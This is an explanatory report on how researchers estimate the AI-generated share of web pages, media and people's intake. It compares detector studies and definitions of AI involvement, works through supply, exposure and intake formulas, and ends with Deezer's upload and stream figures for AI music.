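# Measuring How Much of People's Information Intake Is AI-Generated

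## The question, and why its answers differ so widely

AI-generated content is text, sound, images or video that a computer model produced in response to an instruction. It became common after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In one day a person may read a reporter's news article and a chatbot's product description, hear a song from a music generator, watch a film, and read a paragraph that a search engine generated in response to a search. The question is how much of this content AI generated. To answer it, a researcher has to know how each item was made and how much of it reached the person. Most published figures cover only how items were made.

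Researchers want to measure AI-generated content for several reasons. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on text from the public web, so AI writing there shapes later models. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found AI-written pages less diverse in ideas. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in *Facing reality?* (2022) that large numbers of fakes undermine trust in official facts and help people manipulate public opinion. A single percentage will not serve every purpose, because training data depends on what people publish, while trust and opinion depend on what they take in.

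Estimates from 2026 of AI's share of the written web range from about 10% to about 50%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through Open Pangram, a detector that judges from a text whether AI wrote it (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). It flagged 10% of all the pages and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram with a second detector, corrected the results for known errors, and estimated that 24% of pages in all languages, and 32.8% of English pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The marketing agency Graphite ran English-language articles with dates up to March 2026 through three detectors and found that about half of new ones were mainly AI-written, according to Axios' *AI hasn't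 overtaken human writers online*. All of these figures measure what was published rather than what people read.

### Numerator and denominator

The AI-generated share is the number of items that count as AI-made divided by the number of all items under study. If a person comes across 40 items in an hour and AI made 6 of them, the share is 15%. If people drafted 3 of the other items and had AI revise them heavily, counting those as AI-made raises the share to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%.

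The web studies differ in what they count as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues count a page if AI generated or edited its text. Graphite counts an article only if detectors classify most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted. The Pew team counts a page if Open Pangram scores it at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), a cut-off they chose to match the results of a commercial detector.

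The choice of denominator can change the result even more. In the August 2026 data of Visokay and colleagues, the same detectors give an estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The estimate is 29.5% for .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses.

Differences in definition do not explain all of the variation. Pew's figure of 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% both describe English-language pages from the same archive, about a month apart, so the gap must come from how the two teams selected pages and treated their detectors' output.

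### Stock and flow

A stock is everything that exists at a given date, and a flow is what people add during a period. If a library has 900 books from before 2022 and has bought 100 since, 35 of them written by AI, then AI wrote 35% of the flow and 3.5% of the stock.

Pew's 10% figure describes a snapshot that mixes new pages with old ones, many of which date from before the models existed, while its 35% figure describes only newer pages. When the study came out, The Next Web (2026) remarked that everyone was quoting the larger figure, which applies to a much smaller slice of the internet. If AI wrote 35% of the newer pages and practically none of the older ones, an overall share of 10% implies that roughly 29% of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT. That is only a rough check, because the 35% is strictly a share of new pages with a publication date that software can read. Only 10% to 15% of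 all pages have one, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, but for new websites between 2022 and 2025, so the match is encouraging without being a replication.

The distinction between stock and flow also explains how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has barely moved since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. If about half of new pages are AI-written but only a quarter of existing pages are, each month's additions raise the overall share, even if the AI share of new pages stays flat.

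This explains the rise but not the acceleration. If the flow is constant, the stock should rise more and more slowly as it approaches the level of the flow. So either pages are turning over faster than they used to, or AI is spreading through material that Graphite leaves out, perhaps product pages or old pages that their owners have since rewritten.

### Sample and sampling frame

Nobody can check the whole web, so researchers take a random sample of pages from a sampling frame, the list or archive of everything they could have picked. If a pollster takes names from a directory of landline numbers, the frame is landline owners. Calling ten times as many of them makes the result more precise, but the poll still leaves out people who own only a mobile phone.

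The web studies are limited more by where their pages come from than by how many they sample. With 10,000 pages and a result of 10%, chance accounts for an error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. The Pew team, Visokay and colleagues, and Graphite all drew from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of publicly accessible pages roughly once a month. Pages behind a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented. Some paywalled publishers block the archive, and since people presumably write most of what those publishers sell, the human share may be higher than Graphite's data suggest, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*.

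Visokay and colleagues concede that Common Crawl's coverage is neither complete nor uniform. They defend using it because they know of no public alternative from which a researcher can draw pages with known probabilities, and because its snapshots go back far enough to show how detectors behave on text from before ChatGPT. That seems a fair defence for studying the written public web, but the omissions are much larger when the aim is to measure people's intake. The study keeps only pages with at least 500 characters of text, which is 58% of what the archive captured between 2019 and August 2026, and does not try to judge pictures or video. It also excludes anything a person sees in a private message or a streaming app.

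A count of web pages leaves out the answers that chatbots write, because a chatbot produces each answer for one person without publishing it. Around half of US adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Such a count can therefore understate how much of a person's daily information intake is AI-generated as easily as overstate it.

### Counting each item once, or by its audience

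Suppose AI wrote nine of ten web pages and each of the nine got 100 views, while a person wrote the tenth and it got 9,100. AI-written pages would then be 90% of the pages but get only 900 of the 10,000 views, or 9%.

The 90% in this example is a *supply share*, the share of published items that are AI-generated, with each item counted once. The 9% is an *exposure share*, which counts an item each time someone is shown it. A third measure, the *intake share*, is the AI-generated share of what people take in, measured in minutes or words. If a person spends 10 minutes reading an AI-written article and 110 minutes watching a film made by people, the AI share is half by items and about 8% by minutes.

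The gap between supply and exposure on the real web appears to be wide. In October 2025 Graphite reported that AI had written about half of new articles but only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search, and that those tended to appear lower on the page. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Neither result measures reading, since a high search ranking does not guarantee a click and plenty of well-linked pages have few visitors. But both suggest that AI text makes up a larger share of what is on the web than of what people read there.

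### The forecast of 90% by 2026

The best-known number on this subject is a forecast from *Facing reality?*, Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). Europol wrote that experts estimated as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". It defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated by AI, which includes a real photograph altered with AI software. The footnote for the estimate cites only a 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, by the author and consultant Nina Schick. Readers could easily attribute the estimate instead to the more than 80 law enforcement experts Europol consulted for its work on future technologies.

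Schick was repeating what others had told her, and her versions of the claim were narrower. In an article for ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, she wrote that some experts expected 90% of online *video* to be synthetic within five to seven years, and acknowledged that this might be ambitious. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said some experts expected up to 90% of audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and called the figure "a really punchy stat". Counting five to seven years from the book's publication gives a range of 2025 to 2027, which may be how the claim came to include the date 2026.

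Other versions of the claim give other dates. According to Riva Media's speaker profile, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, the book predicts that over 90% of online content will be AI-generated by 2030. The hedging was also lost. The headline of Harrison's *Experts*, a news article about the Europol report, changes Europol's "may be" to "will be".

It is less clear who the experts were. In *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, Schaefer (2021) interviewed Schick and mentioned that one expert in her book had put the change only three to five years away. A plausible candidate is Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video and that Schick has advised. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025.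 The timing and the business connection fit, but it is a guess that he was Schick's source. If he was, the forecast began as one entrepreneur's expectation for his own industry. Either way, neither Europol nor Schick offers a measurement or calculation behind the number in the passages that state it.

The 2026 measurements show that the forecast, as Europol worded it, was far too high for text. About a quarter of crawlable pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, and the share is highest among new English-language articles, at around half. Counts of web text cannot test the claim about video, which would be hard to test anyway because the forecast leaves open whether the 90% refers to files, hours of footage or views. Riparbelli conceded in 2025 that it was hard to measure how close the internet had come to his own figure.

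Europol's forecast is still used as a benchmark and gets confused with measurements. In September 2026, an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cited Graphite for the claim that around 52% of information on the internet is AI-generated, and presented this as reassuring compared with a Europol prediction of 92%. Europol's number was 90%, and Graphite's figure is a share of new English-language articles. An estimate from a month earlier put the AI share of crawlable pages of every age and language at 24%.

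## What counts as AI-generated

A text can involve AI to any degree. At one end, a person types a one-line request and publishes whatever the chatbot returns. At the other, a person writes every word and uses software only to correct the spelling. In between, people ask AI to continue a paragraph, shorten a draft or change its tone, and often rework the result themselves. The share of content that counts as AI-generated depends on how much AI involvement the definition requires.

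Much of the writing people do with chatbots is neither entirely human-written nor entirely AI-generated. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about two-thirds of the messages about writing, users asked the chatbot to edit, translate or otherwise change their own text rather than write something new.

Researchers divide the range between human and AI writing in different ways. PAN, a series of competitions for text-analysis software, used six categories in 2025, including text that a person wrote and a machine then polished, and text that a person began and a machine continued. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) divides its test data into human writing and three classes based on how much freedom the model had. For "low-AI" texts, the model could make only minimal edits, one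 sentence at a time. For "high-AI" texts, it got the whole original and could restructure it. For "fully AI" texts, it got a few opening words and wrote the rest.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a text's ideas, what its author decided to say, from its prose, the words that express them. If a student rewrites a chatbot's essay in her own words, the ideas are AI's and the prose is hers. If a chatbot polishes an essay she wrote herself, the reverse is true. The large web studies measure only prose, so they count an AI's argument in a person's wording as human.

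### Where the main studies draw the line

Graphite aims to count only articles that are "primarily" AI-generated. The other large web studies also include human writing that AI has changed. Visokay and colleagues count any revision, while Pew Research Center counts only substantial editing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts whatever its detector labels AI-assisted.

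In practice, most of these boundaries depend on the detector. If an AI corrects a single comma, it has revised the text in the ordinary sense, but no detector could find the change. When Desai and colleagues compared detectors, their test data counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a threshold. Because these definitions conflicted, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts.

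What counts as AI-generated also depends on the measurement procedure. Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by its longest paragraph, which had to have at least 100 words, so a long human article with a short AI summary at the top would count as human. Graphite counts an article as "primarily" AI-generated even if a detector labels it "Mixed".

Labelling rules for images and video depend instead on whether the item could mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI content and content that AI has meaningfully altered. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, but exempts certain standard edits. Under the platforms' wording, an obviously unreal cartoon might need no disclosure even if AI made every frame, while a real interview with one altered sentence would need it.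 Counting disclosures would therefore not measure how much content AI made, even if every uploader followed the rules.

### Measuring involvement as a quantity

A researcher can give each text a score instead of sorting texts into classes. Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram, built the detector EditLens to do this. They took human-written texts, such as reviews, stories and news articles, from before large language models were widely available and had AI models edit them under 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original.

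To do so, they used software that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 for identical texts and grows as they diverge. A distance of 0.03 or less gives a score of 0, a distance of 0.15 or more gives a score of 1, and anything in between follows a straight line:

score = (distance − 0.03) / 0.12

A distance of 0.09 gives a score of 0.5. Thai and colleagues trained a language model to predict the score from the edited text alone, because a researcher who finds a text online rarely has the original.

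The cut-offs still rest on judgment. Thai and colleagues chose the lower one by inspecting edits and deciding which were too small to affect authorship. For the upper one, they looked for the point that best separated heavy edits from fully generated texts. To check the distance measure, they asked three annotators which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. The annotators' choices matched its scores moderately well (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, excluding ties). The scores also look sensible for the ready-made commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, with "Fix any mistakes" scoring lowest and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" scoring highest.

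Some of the main web estimates also rely on EditLens. Pew, like Visokay and colleagues, used Open Pangram, which is a version of EditLens according to Pew Research Center's methodology. Pew's cut-off of 0.2 corresponds to a distance of only 0.054 under the formula above. For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and higher scores as AI-generated. Pew's cut-off is near the bottom of that edited range, so its 10% figure can include pages that people wrote and AI revised.

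*MixDetect* (2026) measures AI editing by multiplying its scope, meaning how much of the text AI changed, by its intensity, meaning how strongly AI changed those parts. If AI completely rewrites a fifth of one article and edits all of another at a fifth of full strength, both score 0.2. This measure closely tracks EditLens scores, with a rank correlation above 0.9, so EditLens probably gives the two articles similar scores too, and a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI wrote half the words.

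Researchers can also record writing as it happens. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change made by the person or the AI. The resulting corpus, AITDNA, has 362 texts averaging 459 words. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is labeled human, AI or mixed. On average, 51% of a text's tokens came from AI.

That average includes 95 texts that people wrote with the AI switched off. If those contain no AI tokens, the average for the co-written texts is about 69%. This figure probably doesn't generalize to everyday writing, because participants had about ten minutes per text and the standard instructions required them to use the AI.

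Even with a complete log, researchers must decide how to classify words that both a person and AI worked on. In AITDNA, a word that a person wrote and AI corrected is "mixed" and does not count toward the AI share. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026), which uses an older corpus of co-written stories and essays, counts a whole word as the person's if they typed its first letter, even if AI finished it.

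Token counts also work badly when AI rewrites a person's draft. Thai and colleagues argue that when a person asks AI to paraphrase a paragraph they wrote, the authorship is mixed even if AI replaces every word with a synonym, because the ideas in each sentence are still the person's. By token count, the paragraph would be almost entirely AI-generated. EditLens might rate it as only partly edited, because its meaning has hardly changed.

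### Ten items under three definitions

Suppose a person reads ten texts of equal length, and a log shows what share of the words in each came from AI.

| Text | AI share of words | Wholly generated | More than half AI | At least 10% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report, no AI | 0% | no | no | no |
| Personal essay, no AI | 0% | no | no | no |
| Club newsletter, AI corrected the spelling | 2% | no | no | no |
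| Restaurant review, AI smoothed some sentences | 15% | no | no | yes |
| Recipe, AI wrote the introduction | 30% | no | no | yes |
| Job advert, AI rewrote about half | 55% | no | yes | yes |
| Product page, AI wrote it and a person revised it | 80% | no | yes | yes |
| Travel guide, AI rewrote a person's draft | 90% | no | yes | yes |
| Weather summary, all AI | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| List of gift ideas, all AI | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
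| **AI-generated share** | | **20%** | **50%** | **70%** |

The same reading is 20%, 50% or 70% AI-generated, depending on what counts. If any use of AI is enough, the newsletter counts too and the figure is 80%. Counting words instead gives 47%.

The share of real web articles counted as AI-generated appears to depend much less on how mixed text is classified. In Graphite's sample, the detector GPTZero put only 6.4% of articles in its Mixed category, so not counting them as AI-generated would lower Graphite's share under GPTZero by 6.4 percentage points. Pangram, another detector, found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles.

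Detectors may find few mixed articles because people who use AI for web articles tend to have it write the whole thing, and use it for editing on emails and homework. But detectors may also score mixed texts as almost entirely human or almost entirely AI. When Thai and colleagues ran AI-polished texts through the 2025 version of Pangram, nearly all scored close to 0 or close to 1, regardless of how much they had been polished. The low numbers of mixed articles are therefore weak evidence that such articles are rare.

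### Hard cases

Spoken content should be classified separately by who wrote the words and who produced the voice. If a voice generator reads a script written by a person, only the sound is AI-generated. If a presenter reads out a chatbot's text, only the words are AI-generated, and software that checks the audio for synthetic speech would not flag it. Someone studying fake voices should count only the first case, while someone studying whose wording listeners take in should count only the second.

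An AI summary of a news report presents a reporter's findings in an AI's words. It seems reasonable to count the summary as AI-generated and the report as human-written, since they are separate texts and a person may read only one of them.

Phone photographs are harder to classify because camera software adjusts brightness, colour and sharpness before the owner sees the picture. If every adjustment counted, nearly all phone photographs might be AI-generated and the category would be useless. A more workable test is whether the software added something that was not in front of the lens.

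People who make images disagree about what counts as AI-generated. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had used generative fill, which invents new parts of a picture, to fit magazine images to a page layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it. Another described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to calibrate the colours of an animation. LeeYouk interviewed just two creators at this stage, so these accounts show only that the disagreement exists.

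How much of a human-made video with one AI-generated clip counts as AI-generated depends mostly on the unit of measurement. Ten generated seconds are less than 2% of a ten-minute video, but a rule that classifies whole videos may count all of it as AI-generated. Measuring by time more accurately reflects what the viewer took in, but it can still mislead if those ten seconds are presented as proof of the video's main claim.

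### Machine translation

When software translates a reporter's Spanish article into English, the facts and argument come from a person, but the English wording comes from software. In Desai and colleagues' terms, the article has human ideas and AI prose. Under Visokay and colleagues' definition, it would count as AI-generated if the translator was a language model. But software was translating web pages long before ChatGPT, so a count that included all machine translation would not start near zero in 2022.

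Researchers treat machine-translated pages inconsistently. Visokay and colleagues calibrate their detectors on pages from before 2022, which they assume contain little AI text, so their method will tend to count a flagged machine translation from 2019 as an error. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English text from their collection of trusted human writing because they suspected machine translation.

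Some evidence suggests that machine translation is common on the web, but it does not give a share of pages. Dolezal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that many sentences on the web exist in several languages, in translations poor enough to suggest that machines made them. Such sentences made up a large part of the text in languages with little text online. People who read mainly in those languages may therefore take in far more machine-made prose than the figures for AI-generated text imply. Supply figures also miss the machine wording produced when a reader's browser translates a human-written page.

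### A strict or a broad definition

The case for counting only wholly generated items is that the result has a clear meaning, since no person wrote any of them. It also separates a person who uses AI to tidy their grammar from a site that publishes hundreds of automatic articles a day. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help non-native speakers take part more fluently online, and a broad count would put those speakers' posts in the same category as spam.

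A little human editing takes an item out of a strict count. In one dataset of AI texts, expert revision lowered the EditLens score in 89% of cases, by 0.33 on average. A content farm could avoid being counted by having staff rework a few lines of each article, though readers would still be reading mostly AI wording.

A broad definition, which counts any text with a material amount of AI wording, avoids this problem. It also fits how people use chatbots for writing, which is mostly to change text they already have. But it needs a threshold for "material", and *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in scientific writing, points out that mixed texts have no fixed boundary and that the choice depends on how much AI editing one accepts. If the threshold is very low, the share of text counted as AI-generated will approach 100% as AI correction becomes standard in word processors and phones,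 and it will then be of little use for describing what people read.

A strict count suits questions about automation, such as how much spam reaches people or how many articles have no human author. A broad count suits questions about language and ideas, such as whether writing is becoming more uniform or how much AI wording will end up in the training data of later models. For questions about deception, a definition closer to the platforms' rules works better, because a small change to a real video can mislead people more than an obviously AI-generated cartoon.

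A graded measure fits intake best. If AI wrote 30% of a 600-word article, a person who reads all of it takes in 180 AI words. Nobody has such figures for large samples of what people read, but two simpler counts can set limits on the AI share of the words in a given set of texts. That share is at least the share of words in wholly generated texts and at most the share in texts with any AI wording. In the ten-text example, the limits are 20% and 80%, and the true figure is 47%. Dolezal and colleagues plot fully AI-generated websites separately from the combined total, which gives a rough version of both limits.

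## What counts as intake: items, views, minutes and words

Readers skim, scroll past things and close tabs, whereas the ten-text example assumed that the person read every text to the end. If AI wrote the introduction to a recipe and a cook scrolls past it to the ingredients, the page contains AI text that the cook never takes in. Any estimate of intake therefore needs a rule for when content counts as taken in.

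### From published to remembered

Suppose a website publishes an AI-written travel guide of 1,200 words. A woman planning a holiday opens the page, and her phone loads the whole guide. She scrolls far enough for 400 words to appear on her screen, reads 250 of them, and a week later remembers the name of one hotel. The guide has passed through five stages: published, shown, viewed, attended to and remembered. Her intake of AI-written text from this page ranges from 1,200 words to a single name, depending on which stage is counted.

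Each stage needs its own kind of data. Web crawls cover what people publish. Platforms log what they send to a device and often how long it stays on the screen. Researchers have to observe people, for example with eye-tracking cameras, to find out whether they paid attention, and have to ask them to find out what they remember. The data get scarcer at every stage, which is probably a large part of why most published figures on AI content cover only the first.

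The AI share can change between any two stages, because AI items and other items can drop out at different rates. If a platform ranks AI videos low, the share falls between publishing and showing. If people then swipe AI videos away faster than others, it falls again between showing and watching. The share could also rise, since people may read more of a chatbot's answer to their own question than they would of a web page.

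The supply share describes the first stage, and the exposure share describes the second. The intake share should ideally describe attention, but researchers usually have to use the time an item spent on screen instead.

Advertisers have a financial reason to distinguish between showing people an ad and having them notice it. *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025), published by the online advertising trade group IAB and the Media Rating Council (MRC), a US body that audits audience figures, defines viewability as an opportunity to see an ad, and attention as whether a person saw or heard it and to what depth. The accepted methods include eye tracking, measurements of heart rate and brain activity, surveys, and models that predict attention from signals such as scrolling. The guidelines also encourage companies to report attentive time as a proportion of viewable time, a ratio that would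 be useful for converting screen time into intake. But they don't cover attention to editorial content on its own, so they give no standard for attention to a news article or a friend's post.

Memory is a poor basis for measuring the AI-generated share of people's intake, because people can remember a fact without remembering where it came from, let alone whether AI wrote it. Memory matters more to researchers who study persuasion, for whom a forgotten article may hardly count.

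### How companies count a view

The basic rule for online ads, from MRC (2014), separates served ads, which a server has sent to the browser, from viewable ones. An ordinary ad is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on the visible part of an active browser tab for at least one continuous second. A video ad needs two continuous seconds. An ad at the bottom of a page is served but not viewable if nobody scrolls down to it. Measurers must also exclude traffic from bots, programs that load pages or play media automatically.

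The rule fits social feeds badly because people scroll through them quickly and often scroll back. MRC allowed only one viewable impression per ad in a session, however often the ad returned to the screen, and left feeds for further study. According to Cynopsis' *MRC finalizes mobile viewability guidelines*, MRC's later rules for phones kept the one-second minimum but added a separate count for feed ads in view for between half a second and a second. IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) summarises a stricter MRC standard, which requires all of a video ad's pixels to be in view for two seconds and some confirmation that a person is present.

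Most platforms set a lower bar for their own view counts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view when a post on Facebook's feed covers at least half of the screen for a quarter of a second. Meta also counts viewers, so a person who sees the same post once a day for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. The social network X counts a view from any logged-in person who views a post, including its author, according to X's *About view counts*. Music services require more, and Spotify counts a stream only after 30 seconds of play, according to its *How your streams are counted*.

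YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August 2026 it would count a view from the first frame in every format, including videos that start by themselves on the home page. The old count, which requires a click or watching past the first few seconds, continues as "engaged views". If people skip AI videos sooner than others, the new rule raises AI's share of views with no change in what anyone watches. AI's shares before and after that date are therefore comparable only if both use engaged views. YouTube still counts preview images separately, as thumbnail impressions, when people see them without playing the video, so view counts leave out any AI-made previews seen this way.

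An example shows how much the unit matters. Someone swipes through 30 short videos, 12 AI-generated and 18 human-made. She leaves 9 of the AI videos and 6 of the human-made ones after half a second. She watches the other 3 AI videos for 20 seconds each and the other 12 human-made ones for 40 seconds each.

| What counts | AI-generated | All | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every video that starts | 12 | 30 | 40% |
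| Videos watched for at least 2 seconds | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Videos watched for at least 30 seconds | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Seconds watched | 64.5 | 547.5 | 12% |

Raising the time threshold lowers the AI share here only because she skips AI videos more readily than other videos. If she had preferred them, the share would have gone up.

Measuring intake by time has the advantage that a long film counts for more than a clip. Netflix publishes hours viewed and divides them by running time to get what it calls views, according to its *What We Watched*. In Netflix's *Top 10 Week of June 12*, *Extraction 2* has 88.38 million hours viewed and a running time of 2.07 hours, which makes nearly 43 million views. Two people who each watch half of the film add one view in total. Hours are more useful for calculating an intake share, because dividing by running time removes information about how much time people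 spent watching.

Minutes have weaknesses too. If a television is on in the background while its owner scrolls through a phone, each minute is counted twice, once for each medium. Minutes also don't measure how much a medium conveys. If a person reads chatbot answers for ten minutes at 240 words a minute and then listens to a newsreader for ten minutes at 150, the AI share is 50% by time and 62% by words. Words are the better unit for questions about language and how intake shapes people's habits of expression, but they leave out music and pictures, so an estimate that covers every medium almost has to use time.

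### From supply share to exposure share

Studies of supply are much easier to run than studies of exposure, but the two measure different things. For a collection of items, let *v* be the number of views an item gets, and let *a* be 1 if the item is AI-generated and 0 if it is not. The supply share *p* is the mean of *a*, the fraction of items that are AI-generated. The exposure share *E* is mean(*va*) / mean(*v*), the fraction of all views that go to AI-generated items.

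The covariance of *v* and *a* measures whether AI items tend to get more or fewer views than average. By definition, Cov(*v*, *a*) = mean(*va*) − mean(*v*) × mean(*a*). Rearranging this for mean(*va*) and dividing by mean(*v*) gives

E = p + Cov(v, a) / mean(v)

If AI items get as many views on average as other items, the covariance is zero and the supply share equals the exposure share. Otherwise, the two shares differ by the second term.

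A second version of the formula uses a ratio that is easier to picture. Let *r* be the average number of views of an AI item divided by the average for a human-made item. If human-made items average *m* views, AI items average *rm*. For every 100 items, AI items then get 100*prm* views and the others get 100(1 − *p*)*m*. The common factors cancel, which leaves

E = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose a site has ten videos. Four are AI-generated and get 50 views each, and six are human-made and get 200 each. The supply share is 40% and *r* is 50/200 = 0.25, so the exposure share is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14.3%. The covariance gives the same answer. The mean number of views is 140 and mean(*va*) is 20, so the covariance is 20 − 140 × 0.4 = −36. Dividing by 140 gives −25.7 percentage points, which lowers the 40% supply share to an exposure share of 14.3%.

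We can convert views to minutes with one more ratio, *s*, which is the average time people spend on a view of an AI item divided by the average for a human-made one. Replacing *r* with *rs* in the formula turns the exposure share into the intake share. If people watch the AI videos for half as long, *s* is 0.5 and the intake share is 7.7%.

Even when *r* is low, AI content can have a large exposure share if its supply share is high enough. If AI items average a tenth as many views as other items, a supply share of 50% gives an exposure share of 9%, and a supply share of 90%, the figure in Europol's forecast, gives 47%.

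The formula is exact, but *r* is hard to estimate because audiences are uneven. If one of the four AI videos gets 2,000 more views, the exposure share on the ten-video site jumps from 14% to 65%, while the supply share stays at 40%. A researcher who samples published items at random will usually miss the rare hit and underestimate the audience for whichever kind of content produced it. Sampling views at random avoids this problem, but generally only the platform can do that. Some AI content becomes a hit. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that AI music projects such as Xania Monet have reached the Billboard charts, and TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026) says a computer-generated song topped the iTunes charts in five countries in April 2026.

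### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer publishes figures for both supply and exposure, so the two can be compared. Since January 2025 it has used its own detector to find fully AI-generated tracks. In April 2026 such tracks made up more than 44% of daily uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams, and the company identified around 85% of those streams as fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

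The fraud exploits how streaming services pay. Spotify, Apple Music and several others give each artist a share of the royalty pool that matches their share of all streams, as Michigan Public explains. The Next Web (2026) describes how fraudsters generate thousands of songs, upload them in bulk and pay for bots or "streaming farms" to play them. Even a few fake plays per track bring in money if there are enough tracks, and one American pleaded guilty to a scheme worth $8 million. No person hears most of these plays, so they do not belong in an estimate of what people take in.

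Deezer classed 8% of all streams on its platform in 2025 as fraudulent (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). Out of every 10,000 streams, AI tracks get 100 to 300, and removing the 85% of those classed as fraudulent leaves 15 to 45. Removing all 800 fraudulent streams from the total leaves 9,200, so AI tracks make up about 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine streams.

The 85% is less certain than the calculation implies. Deezer says "up to 85%", and that figure is for 2025, while the stream share is from 2026. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) reported that Deezer's estimate in November 2025 was up to 70%, which would put the genuine share at 0.3% to 1%. Even at 85%, the figures suggest that AI tracks account for only 85 to 255 of the 800 fraudulent streams in every 10,000, so between two-thirds and nine-tenths of fake plays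 go to music that Deezer does not classify as AI-generated.

The AI-generated share of daily uploads to Deezer has kept rising. Deezer estimated it at 18% in April 2025, according to the magazine of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, and at more than 28% that September (Deezer, 2025). By January 2026 it was about 39%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. In June 2026, Deezer received about 90,000 AI tracks a day, and their share of uploads passed 50% for the first time, but only on peak days. Wendel (2026) repeats the peak-day figure in an October update, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

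The stream share was 1% to 3% in January, April, July and October, so it could have tripled over that period without leaving the range.

### How far the Deezer case generalises

Comparing the AI share of uploads (44%) with the AI share of streams (1% to 3%) exaggerates how much listeners avoid AI tracks, because streams draw on the whole catalogue, including decades of music from before AI generators existed. The formula therefore needs the AI share of the catalogue. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* compares this with a catalogue of 120 million songs. That is about 11%, not the roughly 1% Paste reports.

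If *p* is 44%, the genuine stream share implies that an AI track gets 0.2% to 0.6% as many real plays as a non-AI track. If *p* is 11%, the range is 1.3% to 3.9%, about six times as high. People seldom play AI tracks in either case, but the 44%, a flow figure, makes the gap look much larger than it is.

Even the 11% is uncertain. According to Wendel, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. Subtracting the 13.4 million from 2025 leaves almost 29 million in eight months, or nearly 120,000 a day, but the company never reported receiving more than about 90,000 a day. The total may include older tracks that Deezer found by scanning its existing catalogue. If so, Deezer had more than 13.4 million AI tracks at the end of 2025, and the true ratio of plays is lower than 1.3% to 3.9%.

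Deezer's policy also reduces streams of AI tracks. The service removes detected AI tracks from algorithmic recommendations and leaves them out of its editors' playlists, and gives this as the reason for their low share of streams. So *r* on Deezer reflects what the service promotes as well as what people like. Similar policies may spread, since Spotify has said it will keep AI artists out of its recommendations, according to the entertainment newsletter The Ankler. A social network that recommends AI videos as readily as other videos could have a much higher *r* with the same audience.

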